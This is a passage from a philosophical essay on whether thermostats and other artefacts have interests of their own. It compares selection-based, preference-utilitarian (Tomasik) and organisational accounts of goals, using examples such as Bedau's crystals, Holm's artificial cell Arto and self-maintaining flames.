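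Nguyen stresses in *A Functional Naturalism* that Bedau's crystals exist in a lifeless world, where nothing happens for the sake of anything else. A crystal that comes out less sticky isn't defective, and it would be odd to feel sorry for it. Nguyen also notes that Basl and Sandler declare selection sufficient for goal-directedness after only a brief discussion.

Their answer to Boorse doesn't work for the crystals, because stickiness explains why the later sticky crystals came to exist at all. It does work for Bedau's other example, a stick pinned against a rock by its own backwash, because the backwash explains only why the stick stays there. Nguyen mentions another possible reply, that selection creates functions only in the parts of living things. If Basl adopted it, he would have to exclude thermostats and rely on the distinction between living and non-living things, which he and Sandler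 rejected as arbitrary. The reply might also fail to exclude the crystals, since Bedau later defended a theory of life that counts them as alive, although Nguyen calls that theory extremely controversial.

The reply that best fits Basl's position is to accept that the crystals have ends too. He already accepts that corkscrews do, and if teleo interests have no moral importance, a few more of them do no harm. But this makes it harder to infer that a thing has interests because it has ends. Basl defends that step by saying that it seems intuitively good for a thing to realise its ends. As Moosavi points out, we can define "end" so that anything with a history of selection has one, but then it is a further question whether reaching such an end is good for the thing.

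Basl has another reply, since he wrote in 2014 that a designer's intention can give a thing ends even if natural selection can't. The crystals would then refute only the argument about organisms. Thermostats would still have ends because somebody designed them for a purpose, while oaks might have none. But if a thermostat's ends depend on its designer's intention, it becomes easier to argue, with Taylor and Moosavi, that those ends belong to the designer.

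### Functions that harm the thing that has them

McShane (2019), in *Against etiological function accounts of interests*, grants that selection may explain functions but denies that it explains interests. Her main example is a plant that evolved in a warm, moist climate. The pores in its leaves release a lot of water, which kept its ancestors cool. Then the climate turns cool and dry. The pores still have that function, because selection favoured it, but releasing so much water may now kill the plant. McShane concludes that what helped a plant's ancestors is a poor guide to what is good for the plant today.

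McShane takes Basl's reply from a footnote in his book, which says that ends are nested. The pores are for releasing a lot of water, but also for releasing an amount that suits the surroundings, and for helping the plant survive and reproduce. All three descriptions are correct, and Basl leaves open which should take priority. If survival does, drying out is bad for the plant after all.

McShane answers that Basl's view still implies that nothing unprecedented can be good for a plant. Suppose a random mutation gives one plant a new way of saving water. The new behaviour has no history of selection, so it can't be a function, and she argues that it can't be among the plant's interests either. Basl seems to have a good answer, though it has to be inferred from the definition that Moosavi quotes from Basl's book. By that definition, something is good for an organism if and only if it promotes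 one of the organism's ends. Only the ends need a history of selection. Survival has that history, so a mutation that has never occurred before can still be good for the plant if it helps the plant survive.

Artefacts pose a harder problem for Basl. McShane imagines designing a car with a button that blows it up after a delay. The button's purpose is to cause the explosion, but being blown up hardly seems good for the car. If designers' purposes determine what is good for the things they make, then no designer can deliberately build in something that harms the artefact. Basl might reply that some artefacts succeed by being destroyed, as a fuse does its job by melting. He might also say that odd results about cars don't matter because no duties follow from them. McShane anticipates this second defence and replies that a theory of harm and benefit can be wrong even if nobody has to act on it.

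Nested ends also work differently in a thermostat. Suppose an electrician wires one to an air conditioner by mistake. On a cold day it closes its contact at 19.5 °C, as its maker intended, and makes the room colder. We can say that it achieves its narrow end of closing the contact but fails in its wider end of keeping the room near 20 °C. This matches the plant, except that the plant's widest ends include its own survival, whereas the thermostat's widest end is the comfort of the people in the house. If the widest end takes priority, then whatever keeps those people comfortable is good for the thermostat, including throwing it away and fitting a better one. Basl could avoid this by stopping one level down, at the end of having this particular device keep the room near 20 °C. He would then need a reason to stop there, and he can't get one from the history of selection, because the maker chose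 the parts with all these ends in mind.

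## The view that any internal goal structure counts, whoever made it

Basl identifies a thermostat's ends by looking at its history, which leads back to the people its maker had in mind. Brian Tomasik looks only at what the device does now. If it has a target and works towards it, he thinks we might say that it has a preference, and that thwarting this preference matters to an extremely small degree. It follows, though he doesn't say so, that a thermostat made in a factory counts as much as an identical one that came together by chance.

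### From Chris and Dorothy to the thermostat

Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, compares hedonistic utilitarians, who count happiness and suffering, with preference utilitarians, who count whether beings get what they want, even if getting it doesn't make them happy. To make the second view attractive, he describes three universes. The first has only stars and lifeless planets, and nothing matters there because nobody cares about anything. The second has one inhabitant, Chris, who believes he is ethically obliged to build domino towers. No other ethical principle exists in that universe, so Tomasik thinks there is a sense in which it is right for Chris to stack dominoes. The third adds Dorothy, whose only goal is to prevent domino towers and who cares about this twice as much as Chris does about building them. Tomasik gives her belief twice the weight, so it is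 best if no towers go up. Applying the same reasoning to any finite number of beings, with wishes of finite strength, gives preference utilitarianism.

This argument doesn't depend on where Chris got his interest in dominoes. If a domino manufacturer had built him to love them, he would care about them just as much. Tomasik doesn't draw this conclusion or make any argument about designers in his essay. He comes closest when he discusses companies and nation states, which act as though they had goals that may match nobody's conscious desires. He says he doesn't care about them apart from the people in them, though he isn't sure he would still think so after more reflection. Part of his worry is double counting, since the members of a company already count as individuals. A thermostat raises a similar worry, because when the room reaches 20 °C both the owner and the device get what they "want".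 Tomasik could reply that two people who share a cold room also both count, even though one heater serves them both.

*Preferences, Health, Interests and Value* reports that Frederik Kaufman imagined an organism that arises by spontaneous generation and has no ancestors. He argued that we could still tell what was good or bad for it, so it would be arbitrary to require that natural selection had produced it. But he didn't conclude that machines have interests. He thought that only beings capable of preferences have interests, which excludes oaks, and also excludes thermostats unless they have preferences.

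Tomasik asks whether a thermostat set to 22.5 °C "prefers" that temperature, and whether we violate its preference if we open the windows and let the room get colder. He asks the same about a computer that someone unplugs, gravity when someone throws a ball in the air, and a knee that jerks when a hammer taps it. His first reaction is that "preference" means the desire of an agent, especially a conscious one. But people disagree about what counts as an agent or as conscious, and he thinks preferences are simpler than pleasure and pain, so more things might have them. Delon goes further in *Agential value*, arguing that agency is enough for moral status even without sentience.

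Someone who thinks that internal goal structures count can at least exclude a falling ball, which, unlike a thermostat, has no part that registers how far it still has to go. The knee-jerk reflex is harder to exclude, because it detects that a muscle has lengthened and shortens it again.

Tomasik includes the thermostat mainly because we resemble it. Animals and people also use sensors and take actions to keep themselves in a steady state, so we can see them as very complicated thermostats. Their extra complexity includes thoughts, feelings and memories. He allows that we could require a minimum of these before a being's preferences count at all, and he leaves that choice "up to our hearts". If we set no minimum, he finds it natural to say that the thermostat's preference matters too.

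The step from Chris to the thermostat is the weakest part of the argument. Tomasik supports it partly with the example of a mouse in pain, which can't think "I wish this pain would stop" but to which the pain plainly matters. This shows that a being can have a preference without being able to state it, but the mouse still feels something. Most people would probably say that a universe with only a cold room and a thermostat is as empty of value as the one with only stars. When a friend told Tomasik that something without feelings is worth no more than a rock, he answered that the goal is valuable to the other agent. That answer is reasonable for an intelligent alien who wants to calculate the digits of pi, but in the thermostat's case the dispute is about whether there is anyone or anything to whom 20 °C could be valuable.

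He also appeals to the Golden Rule, since he wants others to respect his preferences even when something else would make him happier. He later noticed that this argument is slightly circular, because treating others as they want already assumes that their wants are what counts.

### Ten million thermostats and one mouse

Tomasik says that he "might" give the thermostat extremely tiny weight, so little that we can generally ignore it. As an illustration, he suggests that half a minute of shivering for a single mouse is probably worse than ten million thermostats being kept from their targets. Let $w$ be the badness of one thwarted thermostat and $m$ the badness of the mouse's half-minute. Then

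$$10^7\,w < m, \quad \text{so} \quad w < \frac{m}{10^7} \quad \text{and} \quad 10^9\,w < 100\,m.$$

A billion thwarted thermostats would therefore matter less than 100 mice shivering for half a minute. Tomasik chose the figure of ten million to convey how little a thermostat counts, and did not calculate it. It sets only an upper limit, so the true weight on his view could be a thousand times smaller.

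Tomasik's comparison gives a time for the mouse but none for the thermostats. Elsewhere in the essay he argues that duration should count, and that a preference held for a billion years matters astronomically more than one that lasts a millisecond. If he means 30 seconds for both, and badness grows in proportion to time, ten thermostats that miss their targets for a whole year could matter about as much as one mouse shivering for half a minute, since a year contains about 1.05 million half-minutes. A billion of them could matter almost as much as 100 mice shivering all year, which is harder to ignore. But if he was thinking of thermostats that miss their targets all winter, the upper limit on how much each one matters is much lower.

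The sum also works only if the ten-millionth thermostat adds as much badness as the first, and if mice and thermostats can be measured on the same scale. Someone who thinks that no number of trivial harms adds up to a serious one would favour the mouse over a trillion thermostats, and that choice would not assign a numerical value to the mouse or the thermostats.

Another problem is how to measure the strength of a thermostat's preference for 20 °C. If we scored every being from 0 for its worst possible outcome to 100 for its best, a thermostat at its set point would score the same as a person living the best life open to her. Tomasik rejects this method because, for an agent whose only possible outcomes are eating 62 cookies and eating 63, the difference between them would count as much as the difference between a fulfilling life and being tortured to death. He weighs preferences by intensity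 instead. For animals, he compares a decision to an election among the brain's neurons, in which the strength of the preference depends on the winning margin and the number of voters. In a thermostat, the vote would always be one-sided because the switch is about the only voter, and the preference would be weak because there are so few votes. Tomasik doesn't apply the comparison to thermostats himself, but it would give him a reason for the tiny weight he gives them.

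### Whether features add weight singly or only together

In October 2016 Tomasik discussed consciousness and moral weight with Luke Muehlhauser, a research analyst investigating which beings deserve moral concern. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Brian Tomasik* (2016), both thought that consciousness is a physical matter of how a system functions, that it has no sharp boundary and that it varies in many ways. But Muehlhauser thought that a system has no consciousness unless it has certain features interacting in the right way, and therefore no moral weight if moral weight requires consciousness. Tomasik thought that each feature, such as the ability to learn from rewards, adds something by itself.

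A thermostat has a sensor, a target and one bit of memory. On Muehlhauser's view, these don't combine into anything that matters, much as getting three of a combination lock's four digits right doesn't open it. On Tomasik's view, they give the thermostat a small amount of moral importance.

Tomasik's reason is that everything fits every concept at least a little. He pictures a concept as a point in a space with many dimensions. The closer a thing is to that point, the better it fits the concept, and nothing is infinitely far away. For example, a human might fit "conscious" at 99% and an electron at about 0.01%, and a turtle might fit "mammal" at 0.1%. He says the same would be true if we cared about life instead of consciousness, because an electron also fits "alive" to some tiny degree.

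Muehlhauser finds this a strange way to use concepts. We don't say an electron is even slightly a piece of furniture, and we wouldn't tell someone who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine that she should be a little fond of sea slugs because they are only a finite distance from it. Tomasik agrees that people don't normally talk like this but thinks the remote cases matter to anyone trying to maximise something. An agent that wanted as many tables as possible would have to decide whether an electron counts as a very small amount of table, because there are so many electrons.

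The table example shows that such an agent needs a rule for electrons, but that rule could give them no weight. Tomasik's illustrative percentages can't be moral weights, because ten thousand electrons would then outweigh a human being. Moral weight has to fall much faster than fit does, and he left open how fast. The notes suggest that if he treated every weight below some very small amount as zero, he might reach much the same practical conclusions as Muehlhauser.

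The difference between zero and nearly zero matters when the numbers are large, and the universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ electrons. Tomasik told Muehlhauser that he disliked the idea that suffering in fundamental physics could outweigh everything else, and would to some extent like to limit his concern to, for example, complex vertebrates. He deals with this by compromising between moral theories, much as parties do in a parliament, so the theory that includes thermostats has some influence on what he does but doesn't fully determine it.

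### Complexity as a criterion

In *Complexity is a cop-out*, the blogger jackmastermind argues that simplicity is a bad reason to deny that a thermostat matters, though many people would give it and he used to rely on it himself. He says it could mean that a being needs some specific property to matter, and only complex things have that property. That may well be true, but then the thermostat is excluded because it lacks the property, and we need to know what the property is and why it matters. It could also mean that complexity itself makes a being matter. In that case a Rube Goldberg machine, which does a simple job by an absurdly long chain of steps, would matter more than a simple machine that does the same job.

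A property doesn't matter morally just because all the beings we already care about share it. He imagines Helmut, who grew up among blue-eyed people and ignores the welfare of the first brown-eyed person he meets. Everyone Helmut cares about has blue eyes, but he has given no reason why blue eyes should matter. People are slower to ask why complexity should matter, because it sounds more respectable than eye colour.

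The blogger doesn't know of any philosopher who thinks complexity itself is what matters, though Tomasik comes fairly close to that view. He worried that covalent bonds, which are far more numerous than thermostats, might dominate the moral total if they behaved a little like thermostats. He answered that a digital thermostat also has a small computer, a display and buttons, which plausibly add moral weight. In the 2016 conversation, he suggested the size of a computer program as one very rough guide to how conscious it is.

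Suppose two thermostats hold a room at 20 °C by the same rule. One uses a metal strip that bends as it cools, while the other uses a computer and has a colour screen that shows the weather forecast. It's hard to see why the screen, which is there for the owner, should make 20 °C matter more to the second device. Tomasik could say that only the parts that help to pursue the goal add weight. That excludes the screen, but a thermostat with forty levers and marbles connecting its sensor to its switch would still count for more than a plain one. He did say that qualitative changes in what a program does matter as well as its size, but to use that answer he would have to say which changes matter and why. The blogger asks the same of people who dismiss the thermostat.

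Muehlhauser's example of a giant look-up table shows the same difficulty. Such a table could list what a human brain would do in every situation, and using it could take far more computation than a brain does. He wouldn't care about it morally, because he cares about how the steps work together.

The objection does help Tomasik in one way. People who exclude thermostats have to name the property that thermostats lack, and the blogger himself can't see why he should care whether a thermostat has a survival instinct, a capacity for language or an evolutionary history. But even if no one can justify excluding thermostats, we would still need a reason to include them. That requires knowing why preferences matter and whether that reason applies to a thermostat.

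### Plants, robots and bottle openers

In *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines*, Scheessele (2018) ranks machines by moral status without giving them weights. His pyramid has moral agents at the top, then beings that feel pleasure and pain, then things with a good of their own, and everything else at the bottom. He places some existing intelligent machines on the same level as trees and allows that some unintelligent machines may belong there too.

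Scheessele's main example is a robot that researchers told to walk off the edge of a table. It refused until one of them coaxed it into walking off into his arms. The researchers had given it rules for refusing orders that might damage it, so Scheessele concludes that staying intact is one of its ends. He relies on Basl and Sandler's theory that selection gives a thing its ends, and on Kaufman's reply to people who say that a machine's ends are really ours. Kaufman pointed out that upbringing and culture may impose a person's goals on her, but she still has interests that depend on those goals.

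A thermostat might therefore have the same moral status as an oak, but Scheessele doesn't think we owe it anything. He proposes that the only machines we have obligations to are intelligent ones with "functional morality", meaning that their designers have built them to act as if they had moral obligations, and that we should not owe them more than we owe plants and trees. But an oak doesn't act as if it had moral obligations either. If machines need functional morality and oaks don't, Scheessele is treating things with the same status differently without explaining why.

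Capra's *Artifact Liberation* seems to claim much more, but it is almost certainly a joke and so is not evidence that anyone holds this view. Capra argues that a hammer is for hammering, so opening a can with it or leaving it in a dark cupboard is "artifact abuse". He compares artefacts with slaves, whose rights people once thought derived from their owners, and ends by calling for the moral circle to include artefacts. Philosophy Now, which published the essay in 2014, lists only two other articles by him, and both defend the claim that everything is a goat. *Capra* is Latin for "goat", and his author's note says that he "ruminates at the CHVR Institute", which looks like a pun on *chèvre*.

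The joke also depends on a different theory from Tomasik's. Capra's norms come from what an object is for. Tomasik's argument gives no reason to pity a hammer in a cupboard, because a hammer has no target and does nothing to reach one.

### Turning the dial

In the earlier example, an open window keeps the room at 16 °C while the thermostat is set to 20 °C, so on Tomasik's view the thermostat's preference is unsatisfied. Someone could help by closing the window, or could simply turn the dial down to 16 °C. Turning the dial down puts the thermostat at its target but changes nothing else. The heater was already running without a break, and it will now go off only if the room reaches 16.5 °C, which never happens. So the heater keeps running, the room stays at 16 °C and the gas bill is the same.

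Whether turning the dial is as good as closing the window depends on what preference utilitarians value. According to Tomasik, they may value either the state of having a satisfied preference or whatever existing beings want. In the first case, turning the dial works just as well, and he notes that we could also improve the world by giving everyone an extra preference that 2 + 2 = 4. In the second case, turning the dial only removes the goal of 20 °C without achieving it.

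We would usually think it wrong to replace a person's goals like this. Tomasik says that if another agent set out only to make him as happy as possible, it would remove his concern about suffering and fill him with drugs. He would object, because he wants to keep that concern. The view has a fairly good reply, which is that replacing a goal harms a being if the being also has the goal of keeping it. A thermostat has no such goal about its set point, and nothing in it resists when someone turns the dial.

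Tomasik suggests counting how many moments a preference is held for, as well as who holds it. If a thermostat has been set to 20 °C for ten years, that history seems to count heavily in favour of keeping the temperature there tonight. But a thermostat only compares the present reading with the present setting, whereas a person can want in January to be warm in February. If the thermostat's goal at each moment concerns only the temperature at that moment, the last ten years give it no stake in tonight's temperature.

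Pumo, in *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*, takes a stricter view of replacing goals. Pumo thinks agency matters more fundamentally than sentience, and an agent is the algorithm that moves it. Pumo therefore considers controlling someone's mind similar to murder, even if the victim is perfectly happy afterwards. By this reasoning, if 20 °C is part of the thermostat's algorithm, a landlord who turns the dial to 17 °C destroys one agent and replaces it with another.

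But the algorithm could also be the general rule of keeping the room near whatever temperature the dial shows. In that case the thermostat survives the change, and turning the dial to 16 °C does satisfy its goal, which was always for the room to match the dial. The wiring is the same under both descriptions, and Tomasik gives no way of choosing between them, though Caspar Oesterheld has proposed a formula for inferring a physical system's preferences.

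Pumo would not accuse the landlord of anything like murder. He says that repeatedly beating a chess program isn't torture, because the program is a tool. A tool adds to what agents can do mainly by being an extension of someone else, as an arm is, and the best thing we can do for it is use it. A thermostat seems to be a tool too. This clears the landlord, but only by bringing back much of the ordinary view that the thermostat is there for the household.

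### Satisfying a billion devices

If matching the dial to the room is enough to satisfy a thermostat, a company with a billion networked thermostats in empty buildings could satisfy them all with one command that set each to its room's current temperature. Setting them by hand would be harder to justify. It would take about 158 years at five seconds a dial, and on Tomasik's figures, satisfying all billion for half a minute would be worth less than sparing 100 mice half a minute of cold.

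Tomasik can accept that result, since it adds very little good and requires giving up very little. It becomes more troubling if we build thermostats just to satisfy them. A factory could make thermostats that aren't connected to any heater, with each dial already set to the temperature of the warehouse. If each satisfied device adds the same small amount of value, enough of them would outweigh any finite good, including everything that matters to people. Pumo raises the same worry about filling the universe with trillions of small functions that get an instant reward.

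One reply is to value giving existing beings what they want, rather than satisfaction itself. Tomasik connects this with Christoph Fehige's principle of anti-frustrationism, which says that we ought to satisfy the preferences beings have but have no duty to create new beings with satisfied preferences. The factory then achieves nothing. The implication for the dial is less clear. If the thermostat is still the same being after the change, we have satisfied a being that already had a preference. Otherwise, we have created a new satisfied being.

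Anti-frustrationism also makes it hard to say what is wrong with destroying the device. A thermostat that is missing its target has a frustrated preference, and smashing it ends the frustration just as closing the window would. The thermostat's goal is about the room's temperature, not its own survival. Tomasik is inclined to think that a dying man's wish about his money can still count after his death, but a thermostat's goal seems not to extend beyond the present. So the stranger in the abandoned house could apparently open the window, smash the thermostat and leave no preference unsatisfied.

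Pumo replies that agency isn't simply additive. If we took a person apart and kept every cell alive in its own box, the cells would never have the range of possibilities open to the whole person, however many boxes we added. He adds that copies count for less when they are easy to replace. A billion unconnected thermostats of the same model would then matter little more than one, so the factory would gain almost nothing. Pumo accepts that exact backups of a person would also be less important to save. He and Chase Carter, who edited the post, describe it as extremely speculative.

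Giving up addition also undermines Tomasik's estimate of how little a thermostat matters. He put each one below a ten-millionth of the mouse's claim by assuming that ten million thermostats count ten million times as much as one. If they count for hardly more than one, preferring to spare the mouse rather than the ten million thermostats shows only that a thermostat matters less than a mouse.

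## The view that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own

By Tomasik's reasoning, it doesn't matter who built a thermostat or why. Supporters of the organisational account agree that a thing's origin is irrelevant, but they still have a reason to exclude thermostats, which regulate a room but do nothing to produce or repair themselves. If a thermostat's switch sticks, the room gets cold but the rest of the thermostat stays as it was, whereas if an oak's roots stop taking up water, the whole oak dies, roots included. On this view, a mindless thing has goals of its own only if it depends on its own activity as the oak does.

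### How the organisational account works

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) developed the account partly because they saw a gap in the selected-effect account. If past selection settles what a heart is for, then saying it is for pumping blood tells us nothing about what this heart does for its body. They looked instead for a loop within a single lifetime. The heart pumps blood, which brings nutrients to cells and removes their waste. That keeps the body alive, and the living body keeps renewing the heart. So the heart is there because it pumps blood, and we can say this without mentioning its ancestors or a designer.

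They call this kind of loop organisational closure. A system has it when its own activity is one of the conditions for its continued existence. Such a system can still take in material from outside, as a body takes in food and air. Even a candle flame has closure. Its heat keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, vaporises the wax, and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries away the waste gases. Without these effects, the flame would go out. Mossio and colleagues conclude that there is something a flame has to do, and that this standard comes from the flame's own conditions of existence, not from anybody's wishes.

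But they don't think the parts of a flame have functions. Functions also require organisational differentiation, they argue, which means that the system itself makes distinct parts that help keep it going in different ways. A living cell makes a membrane, which keeps the right concentrations of chemicals inside, and DNA, which acts as a template for proteins that decay quickly and need constant replacement. A flame also contains many kinds of molecule, but they all combine to produce one pattern. According to Moosavi, Moreno and Mossio kept both requirements in their 2015 book *Biological Autonomy*.

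Together these give a definition. A part has a function if and only if:

- it helps to maintain the organisation of the system;
- that organisation produces and maintains the part;
- the system is differentiated.

The heart meets all three conditions. Oxygen helps keep a body going, but the body doesn't make it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful but deny that it has a function. A part can have a function without being indispensable. People can live without sight, but someone who goes blind has to find new ways of getting food and moving about, because much of what she did before depended on her eyes.

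This view defines goals differently from control engineering. In control engineering, a system's goal is the state it restores after a disturbance, so a thermostat set to 20 °C has that temperature as its goal. For Mossio and colleagues, a system's goals are the stable states that allow it to go on existing. The thermostat would exist just as well at 16 °C. It might even last longer if an open window kept the heater running constantly, because each switch wears its contacts slightly.

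### Holm's artificial cell

In *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology*, Holm (2012) used the organisational account to repair biocentrism. He imagines Arto, a microscopic organism that researchers assemble from non-living chemicals. Arto has a membrane, a metabolism and a genome, and it can survive and reproduce in a petri dish, though nobody has programmed it to do anything useful. The membrane lets in certain kinds of matter, some of which Arto uses to maintain the membrane. Holm then supposes that the membrane is damaged so badly that it can no longer control what goes in and out.

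Most biocentrists would say this is bad for Arto, as it would be for a yeast cell. Varner couldn't say this, because he based an organism's interests on natural selection and Arto has no evolutionary history. He acknowledged that some possible living things would therefore have no biological interests, so his case for biocentrism was incomplete. Holm wanted to complete it. On his definition, something is in the interest of an organism that feels nothing if and only if it contributes to that organism's self-maintenance. Arto therefore has an interest in a working membrane, whoever made it.

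Holm claims two other advantages. We can discover what maintains an organism by watching it in its surroundings, whereas it can be hard to establish the evolutionary history of even a very simple one. His definition also prevents conflicts between what a part is supposed to do and what is good for the whole. Researchers breed oncomice, for example, to carry a gene that causes cancer. Holm says Varner's theory implies that the gene is supposed to cause cancer, although cancer is plainly bad for the mouse. On the organisational account, a part is supposed to do only what helps the whole survive.

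On this view, telephones and thermostats have no interests because they don't maintain themselves. One objection is that someone might build a robot that does. Holm replies that the difference between organisms and artefacts is empirical and might not always hold, but he thinks it holds for every artefact built so far, including those that shaped our intuitions.

### Basl's reply

In *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, Basl replied the same year that Varner was wrong to insist on *natural* selection. Basl argues that because Arto's makers designed it, and design is also a selection process, Arto's membrane has the function of filtering and Arto has an interest in the membrane working. Basl admits that nobody has a well-developed account of how a designer's intentions and actions combine to give an artefact its functions.

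Holm had partly anticipated this. He allowed that the membrane could have a function that came from the engineers' intentions, but said that on Varner's theory such functions don't give a thing interests of its own. Basl drops that restriction. Arto then has interests, but so does a thermostat, which Holm wanted to avoid. Basl accepts this result, and argues that Holm can't distinguish organisms from artefacts either, because if self-maintenance gives organisms interests, it would be arbitrary to deny that it gives them to other things. That is fair, but it supports interests only for artefacts that maintain themselves.

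The two theories also differ on things that arise by chance. Basl imagines throwing gears over his shoulder while looking for a tool, and the gears happen to land in the exact arrangement of a clock. He thinks telling the time isn't one of this object's ends, so leaving it unwound doesn't frustrate any end. He says the same of organisms that pop into existence, although a dog that did so would still have psychological interests. Holm could agree about the clock, since it does nothing to maintain itself, but still say that a chance duplicate of Arto needs its membrane. So the clock doesn't favour Basl's theory over Holm's, and the duplicate of Arto seems to favour Holm's.

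### Three thermostats

One way to exclude thermostats would be to say that only dynamic systems have interests. But Basl and Sandler pointed out that computers and thermostats also respond to disturbances, which leaves metabolism as the main difference between them and organisms. They suspected that metabolising is just part of being alive, so relying on it would assume what biocentrists have to prove.

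The organisational account gives a reason why metabolism might matter. Metabolism is how an organism keeps producing the parts that keep it in existence, and in principle something that nobody would call alive could do that too. The account also distinguishes two abilities that "dynamic" covers, a thermostat's ability to respond to disturbances in the room and a cell's ability to respond to threats to itself.

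Some artefacts fall between the thermostat and the cell. A thermostat that controls the heating in a mountain hut might have damp in its case. If the hut froze, the damp would turn to ice and crack the circuit board. By heating the hut, the thermostat keeps its circuit intact and so remains able to heat the hut. A much more advanced device might harvest power from light and make new switches, sensors and panels out of scrap, as well as the tools it makes them with.

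| | Does its activity help to keep it going? | Does it produce and maintain its own parts? | Is it differentiated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | No | No | No |
| Thermostat in the hut | Yes, in freezing weather | It protects them but doesn't produce them | No |
| Self-rebuilding thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes |

According to Mossio and colleagues, a system is differentiated only if it generates its own distinct parts, so having a variety of components is not enough. An ordinary thermostat has several parts that do different jobs, but a factory made them.

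The thermostat in the hut is a problem for Holm, who treats self-maintenance as enough for having interests. He defines self-maintenance as acting on one's surroundings so as to keep up at least some of the conditions for one's own existence. The thermostat seems to do that, and so does a computer that cools its processor. If so, his view implies that some existing artefacts have interests. Holm could reply that thermostats and computers still exist when they are switched off, whereas a flame no longer exists once it stops burning. Like a flame, the systems that Mossio and colleagues describe last only while energy and matter flow through them. This seems a good reply, but Holm would have to add that condition to his definition.

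Even if the thermostat in the hut has a goal of its own, that goal is to keep its circuit from freezing, and the set point is irrelevant to that goal. Someone who opens a window and lets the hut cool from 20 °C to 16 °C therefore doesn't harm the thermostat.

The self-rebuilding device meets every condition. Its first parts may have come from a factory, but researchers assembled Arto too. Warmth is good for the device if its tools jam below 18 °C, and an open window that keeps the room at 16 °C is then bad for it. If the tools work at any temperature, the device heats the room only for the people in it. Moosavi similarly argues that Merino sheep have the end of producing wool because people bred them for long wool, but that staying alive is an end of their own. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, define closure as a network of constraints that depend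 on one another, which is stricter than Holm's definition of self-maintenance. They think closure is highly unlikely to occur outside biology, though they allow that ecosystems might have it.

### Flames, sticks and panic attacks

Mossio and colleagues list hurricanes, whirlwinds and flames among self-maintaining systems. Holm acknowledges that on his definition these may have interests in the same sense as flowers and butterflies, which he regards as the main problem for his view. He considers also requiring differentiation, which would exclude flames, but decides to accept that such systems may have interests. He says that a scientific account of purpose may change which things we think have purposes, and that a hurricane's interests need not matter morally. Moosavi asks Basl why real interests should count for nothing, and the same question applies to Holm. Basl himself calls naturally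 occurring hurricanes a clear example of things with neither functions nor goals, and thinks Holm's account forces us to concede much more than his own does.

In *Teleology and biocentrism*, Holm (2017) criticised Basl and Sandler for relying on selection and examined whether an organisational account could help biocentrists instead. Moosavi cites this paper and a 2022 paper by Hoffmann for the worry that flames and hurricanes would turn out to have a good of their own. She also reports that Holm and Hoffmann both think the organisational account may be a more promising solution to the Problem of Scope than the selected-effect account.

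Requiring differentiation would solve the problem of flames, but the requirement needs a justification. Mossio and colleagues introduced it to explain why the *parts* of a flame have no functions, since no part contributes anything of its own. It isn't obvious why that should decide whether anything is good for the flame as a whole. If a system has an interest in continuing because its existence depends on its activity, a flame meets that condition however few parts it has.

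There is also reason to doubt that flames maintain themselves in any interesting sense, because a candle flame keeps itself alight by using up its candle. *On the naturalisation of teleology* contains a general version of this objection, which is that self-organised systems use energy or material as fast as they can and so undermine the conditions they depend on. According to the same paper, autocatalysis, in which a chemical reaction makes a substance that speeds up the reaction, fits some definitions of a self-producing system but has no goals.

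Moosavi thinks Bedau's stick, pinned against a rock by the backwash it creates, counts against the organisational account too. But the backwash didn't produce the stick and doesn't repair it, and the stick would still be a stick if it drifted free. Only its position depends on the backwash. Mossio and colleagues can therefore deny that the backwash has a function.

The reply is less secure if we treat the *pinned* stick, with its backwash, as a system that stops existing when the stick drifts away. Supporters need a principled way to decide what counts as the self in "self-maintenance". The same difficulty arises for thermostats, since a household buys, repairs and eventually replaces its thermostat, which in turn keeps the household warm. Mossio and colleagues allow for larger systems of this sort. They suggest that the sound of a heart could have a secondary function because it helps doctors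 to make diagnoses, and so helps to keep the patient and her heart going. By similar reasoning, a thermostat might have a function as part of a household. But its function would then be like that of a heart, which benefits the animal without giving the heart interests.

Moosavi describes a harder case, proposed by the philosopher Justin Garson. A panic attack makes a person worry about having another, so she watches her body more closely and is more likely to mistake a harmless sensation for a catastrophe. She also avoids the place where the attack happened, so she has fewer chances to learn that it is safe. The worry and the avoidance are distinct products of the disorder, and each helps to maintain it in a different way. Panic disorder therefore seems to have both closure and differentiation, but doctors almost universally regard it as a dysfunction, and it would be even stranger to say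 that successful treatment is bad for the disorder.

Supporters can reply that the relevant system is the person, and that avoiding supermarkets does nothing to keep her alive. They then have to explain why the disorder isn't a system too. Its dependence on her can't be the whole reason, since a tapeworm depends on its host and still has interests if any simple organism does. A better answer is that the tapeworm builds a body out of what it takes from its host, whereas the disorder consists of habits in a body that the person maintains. This is plausible, but it adds a requirement that isn't part of closure or differentiation as Moosavi summarises them.

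### Whether persisting is good for a system

Moosavi's main objection would remain even if a definition excluded every awkward case. The organisational account describes causes, and we can't infer that the heart's pumping is good for the body from the fact that the two keep each other going, unless we already assume that the body's persistence is good. She finds the same gap in selected-effect accounts. *On the naturalisation of teleology* contains a related objection, that organisational theories can't identify who or what ultimately benefits.

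Mossio and colleagues give at least the beginning of an answer. They say that since a self-maintaining system exists only because of what it does, its activity has "an intrinsic relevance for the system itself". A thermostat's switching has no such relevance to the thermostat. This explains why we would look to the oak, not its owner, to learn what its roots are for. But a process can be relevant to whether a thing continues to exist without being good for it, as the example of panic disorder suggests. Moosavi's own value-based account avoids this gap by assuming a beneficiary from the start.

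It is also doubtful that persisting is all that matters to an organism. Biocentrists usually include reproduction among an organism's ends, yet an oak's acorns do nothing to maintain the oak. Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive parts have no function for the individual. They suggest that these parts may have a function in a larger system of successive generations, but admit that the theory of such systems is not yet worked out. On Holm's definition, then, it is hard to see how producing fertile acorns could be in the oak's interest. Rama argues in *Autonomy and Development* that organisms have goals beyond self-maintenance, particularly in their development. A tadpole turning into a frog, for example, replaces much of its organisation instead of preserving it.

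A supporter could give up the claim that self-maintenance is enough for having interests, but still hold that a thing can't have a goal of its own without it. This would exclude thermostats. But a person on hunger strike has a goal of her own that may kill her, so the requirement can apply only to things without minds. The supporter could say that the hunger striker's goal is her own because she wants it, and that a mindless thing needs something else to make a goal its own. Tomasik would answer that an internal target is enough. The supporter's best reply is probably that anyone can change a thermostat's target by turning the dial, while an oak has no setting that would make drought good for it.

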